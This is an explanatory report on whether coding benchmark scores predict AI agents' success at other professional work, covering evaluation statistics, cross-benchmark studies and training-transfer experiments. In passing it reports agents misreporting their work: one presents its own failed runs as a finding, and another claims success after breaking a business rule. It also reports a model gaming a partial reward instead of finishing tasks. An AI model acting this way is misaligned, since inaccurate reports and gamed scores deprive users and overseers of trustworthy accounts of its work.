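A model trained on a task may reproduce a memorized answer, as happened with SWE-bench. To prevent this, Kottamasu and colleagues keep APEX-SWE's 200 scored tasks private and publish 50 others for practice.

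Publishing a task is hard to undo. When Hua and colleagues tried to download the public APEX-SWE tasks in October 2026, the official copy was unavailable, but they found the tasks on another site. The eight memos share an answer, so publishing one would reveal the figure for all eight. Each attempt should also start without memory of the others, because the complete request contains the information missing from the ambiguous one.

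Designers can make a memorised answer useless by changing a task's details, such as the prices and number of chairs in a memo about garden chairs. But a hundred versions of that memo would cover much less professional work than a hundred different tasks.

### How many tasks are enough?

A pass rate based on a sample of tasks has a margin of error. It depends on the number of tasks *n*, the number of attempts at each task *k*, the pass rate *p*, and how alike the attempts at a task are. Statisticians measure this likeness with the intraclass correlation, *r*. It is 0 if two attempts at the same task are no more alike than attempts at different tasks, and 1 if all attempts at a task have the same result. The 95% margin of error is approximately

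1.96 × √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / (*nk*)].

For *sudo L7*'s 60 tasks, with three attempts at each and a 50% pass rate, this formula gives the range of 7 to 13 points quoted earlier.

| Likeness of attempts (*r*) | Margin of error |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 7.3 points |
| 0.30 | 9.2 points |
| 0.77 | 11.6 points |
| 1 | 12.7 points |

The middle two rows use the lowest and highest values that Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues found on GAIA, a test of general AI assistants, in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025). They ran GPT-4o and GPT-5 on each question 64 times. Newer agents may be more or less consistent. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026), which uses 15 tasks with five attempts at each, notes that margins are typically about 1.5 times too narrow when calculated as if all attempts were independent.

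Adding tasks reduces the margin more than adding attempts does. If *r* is 0.5, 60 tasks with three attempts each give a margin of 10.3 points. Ten attempts per task, or 600 in total, reduce it only to 9.4. Using 180 different tasks once each reduces it to 7.3.

Variations on the same task are also less useful than separate tasks for estimating an overall pass rate. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured how much a model's score varied between repeatedly drawn sets of 100 maths problems. The standard deviation was 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when each set had ten variants of each of ten templates. Eight versions of each of 60 memos are therefore worth far fewer than 480 separate tasks.

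However, the similarity between versions helps when comparing them. A memo that is hard for reasons other than ambiguity is hard in both versions, so much of that difficulty cancels out. Suppose an agent, attempting each task once, passes 42 of 60 memos with complete requests but only 30 of 60 with ambiguous ones, a drop of 20 percentage points. If the two versions used different sets of memos, the margin of error on that drop would be about 17 points. If they used the same memos, with 15 failing only when the request was ambiguous and three passing only when it was ambiguous, the margin would be about 13 points.

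Running all eight versions of 60 memos three times takes 1,440 attempts per agent, but each attempt contributes to the comparisons for all three features. Measuring how two features combine, such as whether a missing rule makes ambiguity worse, is harder. If the differences between pairs of versions vary independently, a designer needs about four times as many memos to measure this combined effect as precisely as the average effect of a single feature.

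## Whether coding scores predict other professional work

Before buying an agent, most companies will look at published scores, many of them for coding, rather than write 60 memos in eight versions to test an agent themselves. They will hope that a good coding agent is good at other work too. That hope is more reasonable than critics tend to allow, because models that lead on one benchmark usually do well on others.

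### How closely benchmarks agree

Epoch AI measured the agreement between benchmarks with rank correlations. To calculate one, list the models in order on each of two benchmarks and compare each model's two positions. If *d* is the difference between a model's positions and *n* is the number of models, then

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

The result is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Here is an invented example with five models.

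| Model | Rank in coding | Rank in drafting contracts | *d*² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The last column sums to 6, so the correlation is 1 − 36/120 = 0.70. That is fairly high, but the best coding model ranks only third at contracts.

Epoch AI sorted its benchmarks into maths, coding, reasoning and other, and included only those that shared at least five models with every other benchmark in the set. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. (Epoch AI's notes on its method swap the two figures, apparently by mistake.)

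A correlation of 0.68 means that one set of ranks accounts for 46% (0.68 squared) of the variance, or spread, in the other. If scores on both benchmarks follow a bell curve, it also means that the better of two randomly chosen models on one benchmark will be better on the other about 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

One argument for relying on coding scores is that even benchmarks in the same category correlate imperfectly, at 0.79. They rank about 80% of model pairs in the same order, which is only about five percentage points more than benchmarks in different categories. Some of the unexplained variance must also be chance, since a model's score changes somewhat from run to run, so the underlying abilities are probably more closely related than the scores.

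However, 0.68 is the median correlation across many pairs of benchmarks, including pairs such as maths and reasoning, not the correlation between coding and legal work. None of Epoch AI's named categories is professional work.

### One general component

A second method, principal component analysis, is applied to all the benchmarks together. Suppose a teacher has every pupil's marks in ten subjects and wants to replace them with one number per pupil that keeps as much as possible of the differences between pupils. The method finds the best weight for each subject when combining the marks. It can then find a second number, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much as possible of the remaining differences.

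Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component captures about half the variance in scores. Its main weights are all positive and fairly similar: 0.30 for the science questions in GPQA Diamond, 0.29 for the coding test Aider polyglot and 0.23 for SWE-bench Verified. A model that scores high on this component therefore tends to be good at both coding and science.

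Some of this agreement may come from how Epoch AI handled missing data. Few models have a score on every benchmark, so Epoch AI estimated each missing score from those of the five most similar models. But the first component was much larger than any in random data of the same shape, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

The second component was only just distinguishable from noise. It gives positive weight to tests of agents doing computer tasks, such as TheAgentCompany (0.42) and OSWorld (0.35), and negative weight to a video test (−0.35) and the hardest tier of the maths benchmark FrontierMath (−0.26). The five models with the highest values were all versions of Claude and the five with the lowest were from OpenAI, which is why the post calls it "Claudiness".

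This second component matters to a buyer because office work is more like operating a computer than answering maths questions. Two models with the same general ability could differ in how well they operate a computer. However, the models in the analysis are more than a year old, so their ranking doesn't show how current models compare.

### One ability or many trained together

Epoch AI's post offers two explanations for the general component. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers have to improve each one separately. Benchmark scores still rise together because customers want all these abilities and developers pay to train them.

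Skill at one task has transferred to other tasks in some AI systems but not in others. AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned mainly to predict the next word of web text, yet they outperformed specialised systems on many language tasks.

The two worlds produce nearly the same benchmark scores. Epoch AI's post cites Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced maths. It cites developers' heavy spending on specialised training data as stronger evidence, though not conclusive, because such training might also improve unrelated skills.

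The post suggests testing models on something unusual and checking whether the results follow the general component. But outsiders don't know what developers included in the training data, so they can't tell what is unusual for a model.

For ordinary tax returns, a buyer may not need to know which explanation is right, because a coding score could be a fair guide under either one, provided that the developer has trained the model on tax as well as code. The explanations lead to different predictions when a developer has concentrated on code, or when the work is too obscure for anyone to have trained a model on it. In those cases, a coding score would still be informative if the deep explanation is right, but could be nearly useless if the contingent one is.

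### Mixing old and new models

A model's release date can make scores on different benchmarks correlate, because newer models tend to score higher on both. Similarly, in a school with pupils aged five to 18, taller pupils read better because they are older, but within a single class height barely predicts reading ability.

Epoch AI warns that its own figures depend on which models each benchmark covers. Its data for one METR benchmark range from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank those two the same way. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, whose order is more likely to vary from test to test.

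An extreme example with nine models, three from each of three years, shows how large the effect can be. Models from later years beat all earlier ones at both coding and contracts, but within each year the ranking on contracts is the reverse of the ranking on coding. The rank correlation across all nine is 0.80, which is higher than Epoch AI's median, but a buyer who chose the best coding model released this year would get the one that is worst at contracts among this year's models.

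A more realistic estimate comes from a standard formula for what happens to a correlation when a sample becomes less varied. If *r* is the correlation in the full sample and *u* is the spread of coding ability among current models divided by its spread in the full sample, the correlation among current models is about

*ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²).

If current models vary a third as much as the full sample, a correlation of 0.68 falls to about 0.30. The better coding model would then be the better choice for other work in about 60% of pairs instead of 75%. These estimates assume the two scores are equally related at every level of ability, which may not be true.

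Most buyers choose among current models, and coding scores are a weaker guide to how those models compare on other professional work. Coding scores are a much better guide for a company deciding whether to replace a two-year-old model with a new one, because those models differ more in ability.

Two studies support the worry about mixed samples. Both look for latent factors, which are hidden abilities that would explain a pattern of scores. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, examined 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Nineteen of them had scores on the same five benchmarks, and the first component captured 90% of the variance in those scores. A general factor usually captures 40% to 60% in tests of human mental ability. Krakauer then analysed four benchmarks, covering knowledge, maths and coding, separately for each period.

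| Period | Models | Variance captured by first component |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer takes the fall to 64% as a sign that models began to specialise when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. However, the last period has only four models, which Krakauer acknowledges is too few to confirm a second factor. With four models, the first component captures at least a third of the variance even if the benchmarks have nothing in common.

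Krakauer also found a correlation of just 0.04 between HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, and MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult general knowledge. However, this figure may be based on as few as five models.

Model size can have the same effect as release date. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed results from a public leaderboard of open models. The dominant factor in their scores appeared to reflect mostly the number of parameters, the values a model learns in training. Kearns built a statistical model in which size influences several abilities, and those abilities, plus measurement error, produce the scores. It predicted results on unfamiliar tasks better than an existing method that doesn't separate size from ability in this way. A buyer may therefore learn little more from a high coding score than that a model is large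 and recent.

### Epoch AI's own work

The best evidence for a buyer is a comparison of current models on coding and on other work. In October, Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders used rubrics based on what Epoch AI expects from its employees.

Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch AI's overall index, which combines many benchmarks, but trailed by 164 to 167 on its software engineering index. Neither small lead carried over to Epoch AI's own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the two models tied for first place there, each meeting 65% of the criteria on average.

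A month later, newer versions of the same models produced a different result. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two models roughly tied on the overall index. None of the six models in the November round met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

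A 17-point gap would matter to any employer, but it comes from only 11 tasks. If one model scored 100% on a task and its rival scored zero, that task would add about nine points to the gap between their averages. Epoch AI's staff also do an unusual mix of research, writing and design.

### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work, including game development, product design and data analysis. Researchers at Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety created it to see whether agents that had mastered tests of coding and basic office skills could complete real projects from freelance platforms (Tech Brew, 2025). United Nations University reports that each project comes with the client's original brief, the necessary files and the work of a professional who was paid for it. The projects took these professionals an average of 28.9 hours and cost an average of $632.60.

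Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. At launch in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects and the worst on 0.8% (Jones, 2025, *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*). Agents did best at work such as sound effects, logos, reports and simple web tools.

By mid-2026, the best success rate on freelance projects was still below 5%, according to HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds*. The leading score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 80.9% in February, so a high coding score did not mean a similar success rate on freelance projects.

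Success rates on freelance projects had jumped by November 2026, when Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Coding scores were arguably an early sign of this progress, but they gave no indication of when it would come and were a poor guide to the differences between models. Fable 5.2 leads Opus 5.5 by less than four points on FrontierCode 2.0, but its success rate on freelance projects is about twice as high.

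### GDPx

GDPx has 206 tasks across 11 specialised fields, ranging from chip design and biology to finance, law and software engineering. SemiAnalysis, a research firm known for its work on computer chips, released it in November 2026, and 14 specialist companies built the tasks. SemiAnalysis chose fields where it expects the most powerful models to be worth their cost and left out others, such as government and insurance.

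Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, report that different models led different fields at launch:

- Gemini 4 Carbon narrowly led in software engineering and also led in biology.
- Claude Opus 5.5 led in chip design, hardware design and quantitative trading.
- GPT-6 Astra led in materials science and in tasks on improving AI systems.

Opus 5.5 had the highest overall score on SemiAnalysis' *GDPx* website, at 12.0%, followed by Carbon at 10.9% and Astra at 9.6%. A buyer who chose Carbon because it led in software engineering would have got the second-best model overall, and not the best one for designing chips.

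By 26 November, GPT-6.2 Astra had taken first place with 19.3%, followed by Fable 5.2 with 16.4%. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) nevertheless call Astra "bad at software engineering" in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. This is the clearest recent case of coding results that would have led a buyer to underrate a model. On Epoch AI's tasks, however, Fable 5.2 won easily, so a buyer who chose it over Astra because of Astra's weak coding would have been right.

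GDPx has several weaknesses as evidence. It averages about 19 tasks per field, so one task can change a model's score in that field by five points. Le Fil IA's *Aucun agent IA ne dépasse 12 % sur le nouveau benchmark* (2026), an AI-written summary of an article in The Decoder, mentions criticism that test conditions differed between models. Safety filters also lower certain models' scores by blocking some work in biology, cybersecurity and alignment. A customer in those fields would face the same refusals, but the refusals don't show that a model lacks the skill.

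At launch, nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. The scores varied too little to show whether models that are good at coding are also better at legal work.

### Where rankings hold and where they change

The table compares rankings of mostly recent models. The first column gives the score a buyer might have relied on.

| Score used to predict | Other work | Models compared | Did the ranking hold? |
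| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coding tasks in *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* | Its office tasks | Seven | Mostly: the best coding model came first or second |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Remote Labor Index | Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra | Yes for first place; the other two were about level |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | GDPx | The same three and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Yes, all four in the same order |
| Epoch AI's overall index | Epoch AI's work, October | Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra | Roughly: two points apart, then tied |
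| Epoch AI's overall index | Epoch AI's work, November | Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra | No: roughly tied, then 17 points apart |
| GDPx software engineering | GDPx chip design | Leading models | No: Carbon led in software and Opus 5.5 in chips |
| *sudo L7* | GDPx | Six | No: the order changed considerably |

The six models in the bottom row are Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. The rank correlation between their scores on *sudo L7* and their overall GDPx scores is 0.20. Sonnet 5.5 ranks first of the six on *sudo L7* but fifth on GDPx, while GPT-6 Astra moves from fifth to second.

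That figure is close to the 0.30 in the earlier example of a narrower range of models, but six models are too few to be sure of it. Adding Muse Wonder, which scores low on both benchmarks, raises the correlation from 0.20 to 0.49. The perfect agreement between FrontierCode and GDPx is also weaker evidence than it looks, because four models would fall into the same order by chance one time in 24, and one of the four is far weaker than the others.

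These results suggest that buyers can usually use coding scores to tell strong models from weak ones, but not to choose reliably between the leaders. The critics' strongest claim, that buyers who rely on coding scores will misjudge an agent or choose the wrong one, therefore holds mainly for comparisons between leading models.

### Success rates and kinds of failure

Even if coding scores ranked models perfectly on other professional work, a buyer couldn't tell from them how often an agent would succeed at that work. If every model's success rate on legal work were exactly a quarter of its coding score, the correlation between the two would be 1, but a model that scored 80% on coding would still fail four out of five legal tasks.

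Opus 5.5 scored about 72% on DeepSWE, 64.8% on the questions about Treasury records, about 21% on the Remote Labor Index and 9.2% on DAYJOB: Tax. These figures depend heavily on how difficult the designers made the tasks and how strictly they graded them. To turn a coding score into an expected success rate, a company would need results from several models on its own tasks, and would have to update them often. For example, a forecast for freelance projects based on results up to mid-2026 would have missed the jump that followed.

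The results also depend on the scoring rule. The leading models met 65% of the criteria, but Hong and colleagues report that Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back their work on every task if an employee had submitted it. The benchmark's average also excludes a basic chart-making task, which the researchers removed after Fable 5.1 could usually complete it in one try. Epoch AI now partly automates this kind of chart-making.

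Predicting which tasks an agent will fail is harder still. Suppose two agents each fail 35 of 100 tasks. They might fail the same 35, or they might have no failures in common. Their overall scores would be the same either way, but in the second case a company could get all 100 tasks done by sending each task to an agent that can do it.

Hong and colleagues found different faults in the two models that tied at 65%. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 designed a graph too cluttered to read easily, despite having many examples of Epoch AI's style.

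A record of an agent's past failures can show a manager where its work needs checking, which a ranking can't do. Hong and colleagues found that models were generally better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks requiring judgement. In the November research tasks, Hong found that models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, so asking an agent to check its own draft may not catch these faults.

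## Whether training on code improves other work

Scores on coding and other work can rise together simply because developers train each new model for both, so comparing released models can't isolate the effect of training on code. To isolate it, researchers train a copy of a model on one kind of work, then test the copy and the original on another.

### How models learn from checked answers

Once a language model has learned to predict text, developers train it on tasks, a stage known as post-training. One method, supervised fine-tuning, teaches the model to imitate recorded solutions, often those of a stronger model. In another, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model makes its own attempts and a program scores them:

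1. The model attempts a task several times, typically eight.
2. A verifier, which is a program that checks finished work, scores each attempt.
3. The training software compares each score with the group's average.
4. It adjusts the model to make the choices in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.

A common formula for the third step is

advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores.

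If two of eight attempts pass, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each passing attempt then has an advantage of 1.73, and each failing attempt has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. If a model has a 5% chance of passing on each attempt, all eight attempts have the same result about 66% of the time. Partial credit helps because the software can still rank the failed attempts.

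Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt. One of the coding experiments described below used about 13,800 attempts. A program can check that many, but a GDPval comparison took an expert about an hour, and at that rate one expert would need about seven years. Reinforcement learning therefore favours work that a program can check, which includes maths, code and some office tasks.

### From office tasks to code

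In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained an open model, Qwen3.5-122B, on 363 tasks involving spreadsheets, documents, calendars and web searches, none of which was a software engineering task. They first trained it to imitate 3,000 successful attempts by another model, Kimi K2.6, then used reinforcement learning on the same tasks. The researchers work at Surge AI, which sells training data and so has an interest in showing that its data is widely useful.

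| Test | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 similar tasks kept out of training | 10.0% | 27.5% |
| Toolathlon, which tests the use of many tools | 22.2% | 31.8% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 20.5% | 26.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 44.9% | 47.7% |

In a companion paper, *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) looked for changes in the model's behaviour that could explain the coding gains. On SWE-Bench Pro, the share of attempts in which the model ran a formal test rose from 37.5% to 73.3%, and the average patch shrank from 416 added lines to 112.

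The trained model also checked its work more carefully in both fields. In a library task, the original model read only part of a catalogue, listed 44 books and checked the list against itself. The trained model compared two views of the catalogue and confirmed that both had 347 authors. In a software task, the original model removed some functions but left calls to them in other files, whereas the trained model searched for those calls and updated them.

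These results suggest that careful habits can carry over from one kind of work to another, but the two kinds were more alike than they may sound because the training tasks included command-line work. The reward may also have taught the model to try harder. An attempt that met fewer than half the criteria could still receive a reward of up to 0.40 for making several tool calls, using different tools and finishing normally. Ritchie and colleagues did only one training run, and they note that they didn't compare it with an equal amount of coding practice.

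### From code to harder code

In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) describe the October experiment, which started with a stronger model, Kimi K2.7 Code, and trained it on 1,000 repository tasks and 700 command-line tasks using only reinforcement learning. The reward was the share of requested checks that passed, but it fell to zero if the agent broke any protected existing behaviour. For example, an attempt that passed three of 12 checks without breaking protected behaviour earned 0.25, while one that passed all 12 but broke one of 100 existing tests earned nothing.

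| Benchmark | Tasks | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 60.1% | 64.8% |
| DeepSWE | 113 | 31.0% | 43.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 67.4% | 82.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | 1.4% | 12.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | 0.0% | 7.6% |
| SWE-Marathon | 20 | 5.0% | 25.0% |

Some of the individual gains are uncertain. On SWE-Marathon, for example, the model solved five tasks, up from one. The average gain across the benchmarks was 7.0 points, with a 95% range of 3 to 11, counting Terminal-Bench 3 and 4 once because they overlap.

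Mehta and colleagues think the model learned "a way of finishing work" rather than new domain knowledge. Before training, its failed attempts on DeepSWE were mostly near misses, and the median failure passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature. In one task with 20 requirements, the original model wrote two working functions but put them in the wrong place, so it failed 16 of 137 tests. The trained model put them where the request specified and passed every test.

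The explanation is plausible, but the researchers mostly read attempts at tasks the model had newly solved, so they couldn't tell from these how often the better habits appeared elsewhere. Remembering every requirement and protecting what shouldn't change would also help when updating a set of contracts, but all six benchmarks test coding or command-line work.

### A case of narrow learning

*Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* reports a less encouraging result. It gave four other coding tests to seven public models that other teams had trained to do well on SWE-bench. Three involved writing, completing or repairing functions in Django, the project that supplies 46% of SWE-bench Verified. The fourth, LiveCodeBench, consists of self-contained programming problems.

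The training raised the models' SWE-bench scores by 13 to 33 points. On the other tests, 18 of the 28 scores fell and ten rose. One model, Skywork-SWE, went from 7.0% to 38.0% on SWE-bench but dropped from 47.4% to 41.8% on repairing functions.

The researchers also trained two models separately on each Django skill. The practised skill improved in all six cases, but 13 of the 18 scores on the other tests fell. Many of the changes were small enough to be due to chance, although chance wouldn't explain the large gains on the practised skills.

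### Why the findings differ

The experiments differ in several ways at once.

| | Office experiment | October coding experiment | Models trained for SWE-bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model size | 122 billion parameters | 1 trillion | 7 or 32 billion |
| Training method | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | Mostly imitation |
| Training tasks | 363 office and tool-use tasks | 1,700 coding tasks | Fixing reported issues |
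| Tools available in the other tests | Yes | Yes | No |
| Result on other tests | Mostly higher | Higher | Mostly lower |

The training method probably explains part of the disagreement. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Qwen3-14B on the same maths problems, some by imitation and one by reinforcement learning.

| Version | Maths | LiveCodeBench | Medical questions | Tests needing little reasoning |
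| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 27.7% | 29.7% | 37.6% | 45.7% |
| Imitation of full reasoning | 49.8% | 21.9% | 34.8% | 21.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8% | 40.6% | 40.2% | 53.2% |

Both methods greatly improved maths, but only reinforcement learning improved the other three results. The original model had not had post-training, so some of that improvement may come from learning to answer in the expected form.

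Of the seven models trained for SWE-bench, only DeepSWE-Preview improved on most of the other tests. Mehta and colleagues note that it was trained with reinforcement learning alone.

But imitation doesn't always produce narrow skills. *Terminal-Universe* (2026) trained a model to imitate about 10,300 attempts at software tasks, and the model's average score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 47.0% to 50.0%.

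Reinforcement learning does not guarantee broad gains either. Xi, Guo and colleagues trained small models in one of five settings, such as online shopping or a household simulation (*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, 2026). The 7-billion-parameter model improved by an average of 41 points in the setting where it trained but only about three points in the others. Training it in a simple grid world cut its shopping score from 28.6% to 10.3%.

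Access to tools may matter as much as the training method. In the October experiment, the trained model ran better tests and corrected its own mistakes. The models trained for SWE-bench had to answer the Django questions in a single reply, without running anything, so their answers would not have shown such habits.

*Hybrid-Gym* (2026) reports that practice at writing documentation inside a repository helped a model fix repository bugs more than practice at writing short, self-contained programs did. Learning to navigate many files seems to have mattered more than learning to write code. If so, coding practice might help an agent find and update related office documents, but would be less likely to teach it deposit law.

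### From code to law, medicine and finance

None of the three main experiments tests whether training on code improves performance on ambiguous, cross-document or specialist tasks. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer by testing models on legal, financial and medical questions.

They first compared 18 models with the versions developers had trained them from. Models trained on maths, code or both improved by an average of 11.1 points on maths and 5.8 on code, but lost 0.3 points on the specialist and fact-checking questions.

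The researchers then trained three copies of a small model (1.5 billion parameters) on 40,000 problems each. One copy got maths problems, one got code problems and one got questions from other subjects. The copy trained on code became significantly worse at the specialist questions.

This is direct evidence against broad transfer from code, but it is seriously limited because the copy trained on questions from other subjects also got worse at the specialist questions. If relevant training didn't help, the experiment can't show much about why training on code failed.

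Some of the scores are also suspiciously low. One finance model scored 1.3% on PubMedQA, down from 3.3% before its training. The questions have three possible answers, so guessing should produce about 33%. Many replies may have been marked wrong because of their format. The results varied widely. One coding model lost 23 points outside its training subjects, while a larger version gained 24.

Code may help more during a model's initial training. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran, 2026) cites an experiment in which adding code to the initial training text improved a model's reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2% in relative terms. But reasoning tests don't show whether a model can reconcile a client's records or tell when a request is incomplete.

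A better experiment would be to train one copy of a current model on code and another on office work, using the same amount of computing, then test both copies and the original on the eight versions of the garden-chair memo. Coding practice might help with the contradictory stock counts but not with the missing accounting rule. It might not help with the ambiguous request either, because the coding tasks in the October experiment came with detailed requirements, so the model got little practice at noticing a missing one.

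### Code as a tool for office work

An agent's coding skill can help with office work even if training on code teaches it nothing about law or accounting, because scripts can read and change documents, spreadsheets and databases. The 2025 survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* calls code a "universal medium" for agents. Ivanov and colleagues cite an experiment in which agents that acted by writing Python had a 20% higher success rate on non-coding tasks than agents using other formats.

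Scripts make some work across documents much easier. An agent moving a school trip from Thursday to Friday could use one to search a thousand files for "Thursday" in seconds, but it would still have to work out which mentions refer to the trip.

Ivanov and colleagues tested the idea in Odoo, a program that companies use to manage orders, stock and staff. In one task, two customers wanted 40 and 30 chairs by different dates. The agent had to allocate stock, order parts and keep a profit margin of at least 25%, all by writing and running code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reliably scored above 80% on ten easy tasks, but performance broke down as the researchers added decisions and restrictions.

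Some failures came from translating a business rule into code. One policy allowed orders only from American suppliers. The database recorded each supplier's country, but the agent's script searched the suppliers' names for words such as "American" and "Northern". The script ran without an error, so nothing alerted the agent to the mistake. The agent almost always reported success, even when it had broken a rule.

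The study tested 2025 models on only 20 tasks, and newer agents may do much better. It supports the idea that coding skill helps with office work, but it doesn't show how much of that benefit came from training on code. Tools can also make results worse, as they did for the four GPT models that damaged documents more when they could run code.

### Training on work without a verifier

Developers can teach models other professional skills without relying on code. In reinforcement learning with rubric-based rewards, a model grades each attempt against a rubric, and the score is the weighted share of criteria met. If one draft of a tenancy agreement scores 0.8 and another 0.5, training makes the choices in the higher-scoring draft more likely. *RUBAS* (2026), which applies the method to agent safety, cites earlier uses in medicine and science.

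*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) describes a method for financial services. Specialists grade a small sample of rewritten search requests and explain why some return better documents than others. The researchers turn those explanations into a rubric and compare its results with the specialists' judgements on other examples before using it for training.

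Programs can still do part of the grading. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the criteria for tasks involving images into two groups. If a criterion has a definite answer, a model extracts the relevant part of the response and a program checks it. A model grader judges the other criteria. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes research in which combining checked and rubric-based rewards worked better than using either alone.

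Direct practice can improve specialist judgement. *From Numbers to Judgment* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small model on the finances of European property companies. The model's average score on two tasks requiring judgement rose from 58.6% to 72.8%. The test had only 25 examples, which came from the same firm as the training data.

Rubrics can also help developers prepare examples for models to imitate. In *WorkGenesis*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built 20,000 office tasks around real public files. An agent attempted each task, and a model graded the result against a rubric. When the attempt missed a criterion, the system checked whether the agent, the task or the rubric was at fault, and repaired faulty tasks and rubrics.

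After imitating another model's work on these tasks, a 35-billion-parameter model improved from 13.4% to 25.2% on APEX-Agents. Its Elo rating on a version of GDPval, based on comparisons with other models, rose from 1,053 to 1,352. Under the usual formula, that gap means the trained model would win about 85% of direct comparisons with the original.

A model trained against any score may learn to raise the score without doing better work. Mehta and colleagues abandoned an early version of their office reward because it scored parts of an attempt separately, and the model learned to do well on those parts instead of finishing the task. Similarly, if a rubric rewarded a wedding speech for mentioning both grandmothers, the model might mention them in every speech, however awkwardly. Blind comparisons of the model's work before and after training could reveal this.
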